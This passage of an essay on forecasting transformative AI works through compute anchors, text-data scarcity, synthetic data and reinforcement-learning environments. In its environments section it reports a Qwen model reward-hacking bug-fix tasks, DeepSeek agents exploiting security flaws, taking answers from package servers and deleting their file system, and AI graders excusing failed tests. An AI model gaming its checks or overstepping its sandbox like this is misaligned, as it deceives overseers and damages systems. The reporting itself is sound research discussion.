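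Assuming that the earlier steps have happened is also harder than it sounds. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes this point about a different staged argument, in which the blogger Bentham's Bulldog put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2.6%. Bentham's Bulldog explicitly assumed at each stage that the earlier ones had happened, but Harms thinks he still fell back on general uncertainty each time. As an illustration, Harms divides the next century into years and gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each. The risk in any one year is only 1%, but over the century it implies a 63% chance of extinction. Splitting a forecast into steps can therefore raise or lower the final probability, depending on which outcome requires every step to go right.

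Sanders and Allyn-Feuer expected the objection and answered it in a passage headed "Is our framework a trick?" Their probabilities are conditional. For example, the 46% for chips and power assumes that AI is advancing quickly, and their estimate would have been much lower without that assumption. They suggest that readers who believe several steps would succeed together keep the probability of the least likely step and set the others to 100%.

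That suggestion limits how much dependence can matter. If the first five steps succeed together, their joint probability rises from 1.1% to 16%, and the five possible derailments reduce this to 6%. If all ten succeed together, the overall probability is 16%. Dependence could thus make the forecast 40 times too low, but it can't make AGI by 2043 likely unless the 16% is wrong.

There are good reasons to doubt the 16% figure. It rests on an estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second, at least 100,000 times the figure Cotra started from. Critics replied that existing systems already did well at tasks such as vision with far less computation than this estimate implies. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, could also write text much more cheaply than a person paid $25 an hour.

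Another problem is that some of the ten steps can make up for each other. Better algorithms reduce the cost of running the AI, and cheaper AI needs fewer chips. One critic compared this to adding up five independent quantities, each with an even chance of being above average. The chance that all five are above average is 3%, but the chance that their sum is above average is 50%. When one quantity can make up for a shortfall in another, the forecaster should first combine them and then ask whether the total is enough. Cotra's model does this by combining prices, spending and algorithms into one figure for effective compute. Sanders and Allyn-Feuer allowed for a wide range of computing needs within the cost step, but they required separate successes in algorithms, cost and chip production.

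The list also has no equivalent of o. It includes events that can lower the probability (war, regulation and depression) but none that can raise it. A critic proposed adding three events that could still lead to AGI after a setback: an international race, an expensive early AGI that makes scientific breakthroughs, and a surge of investment from rapid economic growth. Giving each a 5% chance raises the total from 0.4% to about 14%, and even 1% each raises it above 3%. The 5% figures are guesses, but the example shows that when F·d is tiny, o determines almost the whole answer. Sanders and Allyn-Feuer accepted that including such events was reasonable and would give much higher numbers.

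Their forecast is more convincing as an illustration of delay. By "derailment" they meant any setback large enough to push AGI past the deadline. The 70% for war is therefore the chance that no war causes such a delay, including cases where wars occur without causing one. They considered AGI by 2043 so unlikely that, if it did arrive by then, they expected it to arrive only just in time, so even a short delay would make it miss the deadline. When they repeated the exercise for 2100, they got 41%, about 100 times higher. Most of the setbacks on their list would delay AGI for years or decades but not prevent it.

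The multiplication is therefore sound, and the objection to it is weaker than its name suggests. The forecast is so low mainly because it includes one very low estimate, treats inputs that can compensate for one another as separate requirements, and has no upward adjustment. Using only a few steps to convert from affordable compute to TAI can avoid most of these problems. Three steps, for data, environments and engineering, are enough to estimate d. Even then, a d of 70% requires an average of 89% for each step, which will look overconfident to anyone who considers the steps one at a time.

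### Counting each factor once

Dividing the forecast into F, d and o risks counting the same fact more than once, because it can seem relevant to all three. A factor generally belongs in F if it changes how much compute a transformative model needs, or how much a developer can or will buy. It belongs in d if it could still be missing once the compute is affordable, and in o if it could produce TAI without the big-model route. If a factor has more than one effect, each adjustment should cover only the part that the others leave out.

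Mistakes are most likely when adjusting for data. The compute requirement already covers processing all the training data, which is why moving from a horizon of 32 seconds to one of nine hours raises the requirement about a thousandfold. A forecaster who lowers d because "long tasks need a huge amount of data" counts that processing twice. F doesn't include whether anyone has collected the data or built environments that can generate it, and only this should lower d.

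A forecaster can also count a collapse in funding twice, in both F and d. If investors lose interest and training budgets shrink, F should fall. If the forecaster has already lowered the spending curve for this reason, d should only reflect further damage, such as researchers leaving the field before they solve the engineering problems.

Better algorithms can also be counted twice, which makes the forecast too high. Suppose a forecaster expects a new training method to make big models cheaper, and raises F for 2036 from 18% to 25%. With d at 70% and o at 3%, the probability of TAI goes from 15% to 20%. If the forecaster also raises o to 10% with the same method in mind, because "somebody may find a cheaper way", the probability becomes 26%, and more than half of the increase from 15% comes from counting the method twice.

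## Adjust for missing datasets

Cotra assumes that data costs little compared with the computation used on it, which implies that a developer who can pay for the compute can also pay for the data. Money usually does buy data. A company that spends $10 billion on a training run could spend another tenth of that on 2,000 professionals, at $100,000 a year each for five years, to collect and prepare examples full-time. But the datasets people have bought so far, such as translated documents and captioned videos, are mostly ones that buyers knew how to specify. It's much less clear what data to ask for when a model has to run a research programme.

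A forecaster therefore has to check whether enough text exists for a training run of a given size and whether anyone has recorded the kinds of work the model must learn.

### From compute to tokens

Language models process text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A token is about 0.8 of an English word. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. Cotra calculated that a person would take about 3,000 years to read that many.

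For a transformative model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the median values in Cotra's formula give about 10¹³ data points, or ten trillion tokens if each data point is one token. This estimate is uncertain because it depends heavily on the constant K. In a worked example about learning to play video games, Cotra set K at 1,700, and with that value the same formula gives 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, 65 times as many.

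In her formula, Cotra also assumed that data needs grow more slowly than model size, in line with the scaling studies of 2020. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found instead that the two should grow in equal proportion. To make the best use of a fixed compute budget, they estimated, developers should train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used, and GPT-3 had been trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. The finding is known as the Chinchilla result, after the model DeepMind trained to demonstrate it. At 20 tokens per parameter, Cotra's transformative model would need 6 × 10¹⁵ tokens, which is 600 times the lower estimate and about nine times the higher one.

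Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so compute = 6 × parameters × tokens. Combining this with the 20-to-1 ratio gives the number of tokens for any run:

Tokens = √(20/6 × training FLOP)

A run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs about 58 trillion tokens to train a model with 2.9 trillion parameters. A run of 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 580 trillion tokens. The data needed grows with the square root of compute, so a hundred times more compute requires only ten times more data.

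### How much text there is

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated the stock of public text written by people, and they revised the estimate in 2024. They started with the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes. That gives about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They put the total at about 3,100 trillion when they included the parts of the web that search engines can't reach.

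Much of this text is too low in quality to be useful. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that developers could train on 10% to 40% of it without losing much performance. They then multiplied that amount by three to five, because a model can learn from the same text more than once. Epoch AI, where the researchers worked, put the resulting "effective stock" at about 300 trillion tokens in June 2024, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

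| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens needed | Multiple of the effective stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion | 0.2 |
| 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 15 trillion | 300 trillion | 1 |
| 10²⁹ | 29 trillion | 580 trillion | 1.9 |
| 10³¹ | 290 trillion | 5,800 trillion | 19 |

The last row is Cotra's median for the short-horizon anchor, the one closest to today's language models. The Chinchilla ratio gives almost exactly the model size she assumed, so her compute figure still holds after the change in scaling laws. But such a run would need almost twice as much text as the whole web contains.

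In 2024, the largest known training datasets held 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. On that trend, Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up the stock of text between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028, with a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. It could happen sooner, because developers often train a smaller model on more than the recommended 20 tokens per parameter to make it cheaper to run. At five times that ratio, the same compute uses about 2.2 times as many tokens, and the stock runs out a year earlier, with a run of around 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

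Readiness depends on the stock of text in the year when the compute becomes affordable. Under Cotra's assumptions about prices and spending, a developer in 2036 could pay about $45 billion for one run and get roughly 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The matching dataset is about 1,150 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that the stock grows by between 0% and 10% a year. At 5%, it would reach about 540 trillion tokens by 2036, so the largest affordable run would need about twice as much text as was available. By 2050, a trillion-dollar run of 4 × 10³² FLOP would need more than 30 times as much as was available.

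These are the largest runs that a developer could afford, and a transformative model may need much less. If 10²⁸ FLOP is enough compute, 180 trillion tokens will be enough data. A forecaster only has to judge readiness in futures where the compute is affordable. For 2036, most of those futures have a low compute requirement, which usually means a low data requirement too. A forecaster who looks only at the largest affordable run will therefore overestimate the shortage.

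The formula uses the FLOP actually performed, not effective compute. If algorithms become 100 times more efficient, a requirement of 10³¹ FLOP in 2020 terms falls to 10²⁹, and the text needed falls from 5,800 trillion tokens to 580 trillion, assuming the new algorithms still work best at about 20 tokens per parameter.

### Stretching the supply

Buying more text is the least promising way to close the gap. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Cotra's assumption that data is cheap therefore fails for ordinary text at this scale. Social media and messaging apps hold perhaps another 2,000 trillion tokens, but using this text would violate users' privacy, and even all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Images and video add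 the equivalent of about 1,650 trillion tokens before filtering, which the researchers also judged too little to prevent a bottleneck.

Repeating data helps more. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) recounts a 2023 finding by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues that training on the same data up to four times works almost as well as training on fresh data. After that, the gains from further compute quickly diminish. The effective stock of 300 trillion tokens already includes this benefit, so multiplying it by four for repetition would count the benefit twice.

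*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) examines how much a developer could improve a model with a fixed dataset and unlimited compute. The experiments use 200 million tokens and combine repeating the data, making the model larger, regularisation (which discourages a model from memorising its examples), and ensembling (training several models independently and pooling their predictions). Together these methods match the baseline's performance with 5.17 times less data. Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but the researchers could train a single model, eight times smaller, to imitate it and keep 83% of the benefit. When they continued training an existing model on mathematical text, the methods reduced the data needed by a factor of 17.5.

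A fivefold saving would more than cover the twofold shortage in 2036. But it was measured on 200 million tokens, less than a millionth of the effective stock. The researchers' scaling laws predict that the saving persists with larger datasets, but that means extrapolating very far. Part of the fivefold gain also comes from repetition, which the effective stock already counts. These methods save data by using more compute, so a forecaster who relies on them should also raise the compute requirement.

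Developers can also have models write new training text, most simply by rephrasing existing text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a model rewrites each web document in the style of an encyclopaedia article. The rewrites average 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for the originals, but the model can rewrite each document many times.

In the largest comparison, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), researchers at Meta trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures of web text, rephrased text and machine-written textbooks. They report that, with a large data budget, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same error in predicting text five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than web text. The best share of rephrased text settled at about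 30%. The textbooks did worse, and mixtures containing them showed signs of "model collapse", in which models trained on the output of other models gradually lose the variety of human writing.

Synthetic text can therefore stretch a supply of human text, but these results don't show that it can replace it. The best mixture was two-thirds natural text, so adding the rephrased third increases a fixed supply by only half. Most of the benefit comes from needing fewer tokens in total. The evidence that synthetic data can replace human data is stronger in mathematics, programming and games, where a computer can check the answers. DeepMind trained AlphaGeometry, which solves geometry problems, entirely on synthetic data.

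The evidence suggests that developers can work around a two- to fivefold shortage of general text, though doing so takes some extra compute. A 30-fold shortage would require methods that nobody has yet demonstrated at scale.

### Work that nobody has recorded

A dataset can be large enough and still leave out what the model needs to learn. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, distinguishes shortfalls in quantity, quality and coverage. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives the example of financial modelling: existing data may include plenty of finished spreadsheets but no step-by-step record of how an expert built one. Likewise, there is abundant data on programming but much less on research taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth running.

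Developers have started to pay for such records. OpenAI has reportedly hired more than 100 former investment bankers, at around $150 an hour, to build financial models as training examples.

People could not supply long examples in the quantity that Cotra's formula assumes. The long-horizon anchor requires 10¹³ data points, each about a year of work, which would take eight billion people 1,250 years to produce. In the medium-horizon anchor, each data point takes nine hours, so everyone alive would have to contribute about 11,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. If either anchor is right, nearly all the examples have to come from simulated training environments, unless the model needs far fewer long examples than short ones.

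Cotra gave reasons to think it might. Some behaviours take a long time to play out but are simple to learn. OpenAI's system played the video game Dota to a high standard with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about 20, because its fast fighting made up for mediocre strategy. She also sketched a model in which a fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. Nobody knows the right share, which almost entirely determines how much long-form data a developer must find.

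### The case for a long stall

Some sceptics of short timelines think that a lack of long-form data could delay progress by years or even decades. A six-month software project involves at least a million tokens of code, test results, error reports and discussion. They argue that to learn to work at that length, a model needs to train on complete workflows, including failed attempts and feedback, and almost none of these are public. A collection of research papers shows how a literature review leads to an experiment, but it would have to link each paper to the earlier work behind it to show how one experiment leads to the next.

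They compare today's training to teaching a model with three-word phrases and expecting it to write paragraphs. Synthetic data helps little, because models can't generate good examples of work they can't yet do. Buying real examples is slow, and filtering out the bad ones is harder than with text, since many projects fail for reasons that are hard to see in the records. A developer who solves these problems for six-month projects may have to start again for longer projects and for other fields, some of which depend on slow physical experiments.

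Progress since early 2025 counts against the strongest version of this argument. The best models could then complete software tasks that take a person about an hour. By late 2026, they often completed tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, so they have extended what they learned to much longer tasks. But software is a favourable case, because tests can check much of the work and programmers routinely save every version of their code. The same progress would be more surprising in management or laboratory science, where few people keep such records.

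### The case that data only slows things down

Forethought agrees with the sceptics that what models learn from scored tasks still transfers poorly to other tasks, and that a shortage of suitable data might significantly delay the automation of AI research. It is more optimistic about what happens after that automation, in a *software intelligence explosion*, where AI systems improve AI algorithms, the better algorithms make them better researchers, and progress accelerates without much additional hardware.

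Forethought argues that such a process would not depend on ever more data. Better software means getting the same abilities from less compute and less data, and researchers can reuse the same dataset in every experiment. It does expect two slowdowns:

- **The human-quality ceiling.** Developers currently improve their data by extracting knowledge from experts and from things that experts have built. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to construct better examples itself, which is harder.
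- **The "paradigm tax".** Models understand today's methods well because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs about them. A method that an AI has just invented has no such literature, so at first the AI will be worse at using it.

Both would make each step of progress take longer, but by about the same proportion each time. Suppose AI would otherwise need four months to get from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. With the slowdowns, it might need six months and then a month and a half, so the second step would still be faster than the first. Forethought would be surprised if data more than doubled the total time.

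AI would then have to learn the rest of the economy's jobs. Forethought expects that by then it could learn from examples about as efficiently as a person. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience in each. Companies may refuse to share such data because it gives them an advantage over competitors, but they could agree to deals under which the resulting AI works only for them. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year.

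The recording plan is cheap relative to AI budgets. At the $150 an hour that the bankers received, one occupation would cost about $100 million. A thousand occupations would cost about $100 billion, as much as a very large training run, though people who record work they are already doing would charge much less. The plan helps less with long tasks, because recording a task takes at least as long as doing it, however many people take part. After four months, the 300 years of recordings would not contain a single complete six-month project.

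The argument depends most on AI becoming able to learn from few examples. Today's language models train on 100,000 to a million times more tokens than a person processes in a lifetime, and Forethought admits that it's unclear how much more efficiently models now learn from data. It also notes that learning methods transfer between fields much better than trained models do. For example, a network trained on chess can't play Go, but the method behind DeepMind's AlphaZero worked for both games. This is a good reason to expect an efficient method to work widely once somebody has found it, but it doesn't show that anybody will find it soon.

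A Forethought reader raised the most serious difficulty in a comment on the newsletter version of the essay. Research taste has to keep up with a changing field, so acquiring it may itself require learning from few examples. In that case, the intelligence explosion couldn't start until AI already learned about as efficiently as people do, so it couldn't be what produced that efficiency. The essay's answer is that AI could match human researchers overall through its speed and numbers, while people continued to do the parts for which data is scarce. This is plausible for a company with many skilled researchers, but the speed at which people work would still limit progress on the tasks that the sceptics worry about.

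### What to put into the readiness probability

A shortage of general text should count as a short delay or as extra compute. Developers have expected it for years, and Villalobos and colleagues thought they would probably overcome it. Forethought believes that limited data made progress in 2025 slower than it would otherwise have been, but that new training techniques kept up the overall pace. In 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated a 10% chance that scaling would stagnate for lack of data.

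Missing records of long tasks are a more serious reason to lower d, and the delay they could cause is much more uncertain. If Forethought is right, most of the delay comes before AI can automate AI research, and the final step of learning particular jobs adds about a year. If the sceptics are right, the delay could last from a few years to several decades.

Missing data would cause permanent failure only if the crucial examples stayed unobtainable at any price and no better learning method could ever make up for their absence. Karnofsky accepted that TAI could take a very long time if data and environments for crucial tasks are extremely hard to get. But people learn these tasks within a few decades, which shows that learning them doesn't inherently require trillions of examples. The comparison is imperfect because evolution has already prepared the human brain to learn, but the probability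 of permanent failure should still be small. Cotra's 10% chance that none of her anchors suffices may already include some of that probability.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that data causes no delay, a 30% chance of a three-year delay and a 10% chance of a 15-year delay. On Cotra's affordability curve, the probability that the data is ready, given affordable compute, is then about 81% in 2036, 91% in 2052 and 98% in 2100. In 2036, the 15-year delay has the same effect as a permanent failure, because almost no compute forecast has a transformative model affordable by 2021. Adding a 3% chance of permanent failure lowers the three figures to 78%, 88% and 95%.

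These percentages cover data alone. The delay for data partly overlaps with the delay for training environments, because a good environment can generate some of the examples that nobody has recorded.

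## Adjust for missing training environments and feedback

Text records what other people did. To carry out long tasks, a model must also learn what happens when it acts, including how to recover from its own mistakes. No fixed dataset contains the results of actions that nobody has taken, so a developer needs tasks for the model to attempt, an environment that responds to its actions, and a reliable way to score its attempts.

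Researchers call this kind of training by trial and error *reinforcement learning*. The model makes many attempts, a grader scores each one, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment suppliers for Epoch AI's newsletter, describe an environment as the actions the model can take plus everything that determines their effects, such as files or the state of a simulated application. Each task adds an instruction and a grader. For example, one copy of a spreadsheet program can host hundreds of tasks. One task might be to build a table of revenue by region, which the grader compares with a reference solution. If a program can compute the score by a fixed rule, the score is a *verifiable reward*.

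### A bug fix and a year of research

Fixing a software bug is close to the ideal case. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a system that starts from a bug that a programmer has already fixed in public code. The system restores the code to its state before the fix, packages it with the software it needs to run, and uses the programmer's tests as the grader. The tests must fail on the broken code and pass on the repaired code.

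The model then attempts the fix many times and learns from the differences between attempts. If every attempt passes or every attempt fails, it has nothing to learn from. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least 2–3% of attempts to succeed, and one of them might drop a task once about 70% do. Environments therefore eventually stop being useful for training as models improve.

A year-long research project is much harder to turn into a training task. Somebody has to choose a question that is difficult but answerable, supply the equipment or a faithful simulation of it, and judge whether the result is new and true, which no test suite can do. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) assume 64 attempts per task in each of five training runs, or 320 in total. If an expert needed two weeks to review each attempt, reviewing them all would take 640 weeks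 of expert time per task.

| | One-hour bug fix | Year-long research project | Where the forecast counts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for one attempt by a brain-sized model | 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | Affordability |
| Scoring 320 attempts | Automatic test runs | 13 person-years of expert review | Readiness |
| 1,000 successive rounds of attempts at human speed | Six weeks | 1,000 years | Readiness |

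The compute forecast already accounts for the length of an attempt through the effective horizon length, which makes a year-long attempt require about 9,000 times as much compute as an hour-long one. Readiness should therefore cover only the work of building the environment and scoring the attempts, and the wait for the scores.

At $150 an hour, the 13 person-years for a single task would cost about $3.8 million. Cotra's spending assumptions leave room for costs like this, but finding the experts is harder. Unlike a test suite, which costs almost nothing to rerun, people have to review every new attempt, so a thousand such tasks would need 13,000 person-years.

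The last row uses the 1,000 successive training steps from Cotra's example. Copies of the model can make all the attempts in one round at the same time, but the model can't learn from them until the scores arrive. A model may do desk work much faster than a person, which shortens the wait, but it can't speed up a clinical trial.

Developers can avoid some of this by scoring pieces of a project, such as a literature review or one experiment, and hoping the model learns to combine them. That works less well for deciding which experiment to run, because it may not be clear until the project ends whether the choice was good.

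The compute forecast and the readiness estimate for environments should also assume the same horizon. As with text, most futures where the compute is affordable by 2036 have low requirements. A short horizon is enough in those futures, so developers may not need many year-long environments.

### What environments cost and how good they are

According to Barber and Denain's interviewees, most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A copy of a website costs around $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack, the workplace messaging app, costs about $300,000. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. That would buy a lot of tasks, but it is a small sum next to the $19 billion OpenAI was projected to spend on research compute in 2026.

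Erdil and colleagues argue that saving a few hundred dollars on a training task could waste the more expensive compute used to train on it. If each attempt uses 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, 64 attempts use $480 of compute, or $2,400 over five training runs. They sell environments, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the arithmetic is reasonable. In August 2025 they also predicted, less successfully, that within about a year labs would prefer expensive hand-made tasks to large numbers of automatically generated ones. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes about 800,000 checkable software tasks that an automated system produced by methods such as inserting bugs into existing code. Buying that many at $200 each would have cost $160 million.

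Quality is the bigger problem. Barber and Denain's interviewees found it easy enough to hire experts, but hard to manage them and check their work as production grew. A lab researcher complained that many suppliers used AI to produce buggy copies of websites that were useless for training. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 500 AI-generated web environments and found that only 48.6% of the tasks could be completed. Broken links, missing buttons or contradictory records made the rest impossible. Automated checking and repair raised the share of tasks that could be completed to 94.8%.

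A working environment can still reward the wrong thing. In *reward hacking*, a model gets a high score without doing the task, for example by looking up the original programmer's fix. On three sets of bug-fixing tasks, Qwen Team's model initially "solved" 28.6% this way and 40.2% legitimately. After the researchers filtered out bad tasks and monitored how the model reached its answers, reward hacking fell to 0.6% and legitimate solutions rose to 60.5%. So suppressing known tricks is feasible and worthwhile. But Qwen Team expects stronger models to find new ones, and concludes that developers will have to keep rebuilding their graders.

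Suppliers are now moving from software into office work. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Plato, a San Francisco start-up, pays professionals to recreate their own jobs in customer support, accounting and healthcare administration. Plato scores both the model's result and whether it followed the rules along the way. Halluminate, a nine-person company that builds environments for financial work, counts four of the five leading closed-model US labs as customers. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) describes the company's August 2026 test of seven leading models on 88 tasks from simulated company acquisitions. The best average score was 51%. Models often left out required changes or relied on information that later documents had replaced.

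Halluminate's chief executive, Jerry Wu, told Shao that its environments have to double in complexity every six to eight months to stay useful for training. He counts harder reasoning, more files and longer tasks as complexity. If task length alone doubled at that rate, going from one working day to a working year of 250 days would take eight doublings, or between four and just over five years. This is at best a rough guide, but it suggests a delay of years rather than decades for work that suppliers know how to simulate.

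### AI systems that build environments

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, describes a pipeline, run mostly by AI agents, that turns software projects into training tasks. One agent decides whether a project can run in isolation and designs tasks for it. A second sets up the environment and removes anything that gives away the solution. Several others attempt the task, an inspector looks for errors and ways to cheat, and a repair agent fixes what the inspector finds. DeepSeek also trains its model to construct better tasks, rewarding it for difficulty and correctness, though it calls this ability "far from perfect".

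DeepSeek used no new algorithms in the training that followed the initial training on text and images. It attributes essentially all the improvement from that later stage to better data and environments. That's good evidence that environments limit current models, and also that a lab can make environments in bulk. But the agents were difficult to contain. Some exploited recently disclosed security flaws or obtained answers from servers that distribute software packages, and others deleted the file system they were running on.

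It is harder for AI to grade work that has no ready-made tests. Qwen Team built an AI evaluator for whole software projects written from a description. It draws up a checklist of requirements, writes its own tests and gives an overall score. Given up to four versions of a project, the evaluator picked the one that did best on the original project's hidden tests 57.9% of the time at first and 67.4% after several rounds of improvement. Early versions of the evaluator read the code without running it, repaired bugs before grading, or excused failed tests. Adding still more rules reduced its accuracy to 59.6%.

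This is far better than chance, and Qwen Team found that training examples chosen by the evaluator worked better than random ones. But an evaluator that picks the wrong version a third of the time leaves a lot of room for reward hacking. The researchers could improve it only because hidden tests showed when it was wrong, and they would have had no comparable check for a research project or a business strategy.

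Combining grading methods helps when part of the result can be checked. *Agent World Model* (2026) graded attempts in simulated applications with code that inspected the database, an AI judge, or both. On one test of tool use, its largest model scored about 65% after training with either method alone and 70% with both.

### How far skills carry over

Developers wouldn't need an environment for every job if skills learned on checkable tasks carried over to the rest. The evidence so far is mixed. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two small models in one of five environments at a time: online shopping, web search, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world. On average, the models gained 51 and 41 points in the environment where they trained, but only 3.3 and 3.4 points in the other four. Training the larger model in the grid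 world reduced its shopping score from 29% to 10%.

Skills carried over well within a single environment. Practice on easy shopping tasks raised the larger model's score on hard ones from 17% to 78%. This suggests that a developer can extend a model's skills from short tasks to somewhat longer ones more easily than from one kind of work to another. Training in several environments also produced strong results across all of them.

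In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model on mathematics, using a rule that checked the answers. They trained another copy on open-ended requests, using scores from a *reward model*, which is trained to predict people's preferences. Both copies then solved about 80% of the problems on a mathematics test. On a test of open-ended answers, scores rose from 4% to 30% for the first copy and to 61% for the second. Training on mathematics therefore helped with open-ended work but didn't replace a grader for it.

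Part of the explanation may be how much a model has already learned from text. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that training in other fields readily improved models at mathematics, code and science, which are common in training text. Models improved much less at logic puzzles, simulation and tables unless they trained on those tasks directly. If that holds generally, the jobs that people rarely describe in writing need custom environments most.

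These results may not apply to leading models, because Xi and colleagues and Yin and colleagues used models with at most eight billion parameters, and larger ones may generalise better. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), training a much larger model only on synthetic tasks improved its scores on three outside tests of tool use, which is some evidence that they do.

### A twentyfold gap

METR, which tests what AI systems can do, measures ability as a *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, estimates that the horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas than on METR's own set. The author had expected a factor of four,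 and now considers more than 100 plausible. On 1 March 2026, the horizon for such tasks was between a month and several years.

The estimate comes partly from the author's own trials. On two software projects that would take 3 to 30 person-years, AI agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was poor. On a research task that involved improving something experts had already optimised, the agents made between a few days' and just over a week's progress. They were bad at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue.

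When tasks are easy to check, developers can train models on them directly, and a model can write its own tests as it works and correct its mistakes until they pass. The author thinks the second advantage matters more. Moving from tasks the model can check itself to tasks only the developer can check seems to lower performance more than moving from those to tasks nobody can easily check. The factor of 20 is therefore a poor measure of the effect of missing training environments, because better training would close only part of the gap.

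Some readers objected that the tasks aren't really long, because a large team could finish many of them by taking one failing test at a time, with each person spending only a few days on the project. On that view, the true horizon may be days or a week, and how easily the tasks divide explains the results better than training does. The author broadly agreed, but replied that AI able to do this could still greatly speed up research. The objection seems right about what the horizon means, and it gives a forecaster less reason to expect the same success in work that can't be split up.

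The 20-fold figure is for horizons at 50% reliability, and the author thinks horizons at 90% reliability are much shorter. On typical internal tasks at AI companies, horizons are two or three times shorter than on METR's set, and so perhaps 40 to 60 times shorter than on the easily checked tasks. The author also finds that judgement improves substantially more slowly than general ability to carry out tasks, and doesn't transfer well between fields.

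Even so, the results raised the author's probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the same author had lowered it from 25% to 15%.

### Readiness by domain

Since progress is so uneven, a forecaster should estimate readiness separately for different kinds of work and then decide which kinds TAI requires. The table starts from Cotra's curve for when the compute becomes affordable and adds an illustrative delay for each kind of work.

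| Kind of work | What scores an attempt | Delay | Ready by 2036 | Ready by 2052 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easily checked: mathematics, software with good tests | Proof checkers, tests | None | 100% | 100% |
| Partly checkable: office work, much AI research | Simulated applications, costly experiments, expert checklists | 3 years | 69% | 90% |
| Hard to check: year-long science, management | Expert judgement, eventual results | Even chance of 3 or 15 years | 34% | 65% |

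The last row has two possible delays because the timing depends on whether skills carry over to hard-to-check work and whether AI graders become good enough to trust. If either happens, that work might follow soon after office work. Otherwise, developers will need a lot of expert review and will have to wait for real-world results.

Cotra's virtual worker can do any remote job, so it must be able to do all three kinds of work. Its readiness is therefore no higher than that of the slowest kind, at 34% and 65%. But AI might only need to automate AI research, then use the resulting progress to learn everything else. That requires only the first two kinds, which raises readiness to 69% and 90%. Redwood Research cautions against assuming that the first kind would be enough. Most AI research either needs expensive experiments to check or takes judgement to plan and interpret, so AI that excelled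 only at easily checked software would speed up research moderately before something else limited progress.

A forecaster who thinks TAI is equally likely to require automating every kind of work or only AI research should put readiness at about 52% in 2036 and 78% in 2052. If environments were the only missing input, and other pathways had the same 3% chance as before, the probability of TAI by 2036 would be 12%. It would be 9% if TAI needs every kind of work and 15% if automating AI research is enough. The gap is only six percentage points because the compute is affordable by 2036 in only 18% of futures. By 2052, with an 11% chance for other pathways, the probabilities would be 40% and 51%, a gap of 11 points.

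The compute requirement and the readiness estimate have to describe the same system. If a forecaster lowered the compute requirement because a model that only does AI research could be smaller, readiness should cover only the environments and feedback needed for that research, not those needed to train a universal worker.

A lack of training environments and feedback is unlikely to block progress permanently, because developers can train models in the real world. Qwen Team trained a coding model on feedback from users' sessions, and it scored 28% on an internal test, compared with 15% after ordinary training on examples. Learning this way is slow when results take years, and mistakes can harm real customers, but people learn management and science under the same conditions.

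Multiplying the readiness figures for data and environments would count their overlapping delays twice. If each delay is three years and developers work on both at once, combined readiness in 2036 is 69%, whereas multiplying gives 48%. A forecaster who has already lowered readiness for missing records of long projects should therefore lower it again only for the extra time needed to build and score the environments.

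## Adjust for engineering work, delays and stoppages

A developer that has the compute, data and training environments still has to find a method that works at full scale, carry out the training run, and make the result reliable and safe enough to use. Governments, the public or investors may interrupt the work at any stage. If TAI is defined as much faster economic growth, the finished model then has to spread through the economy.

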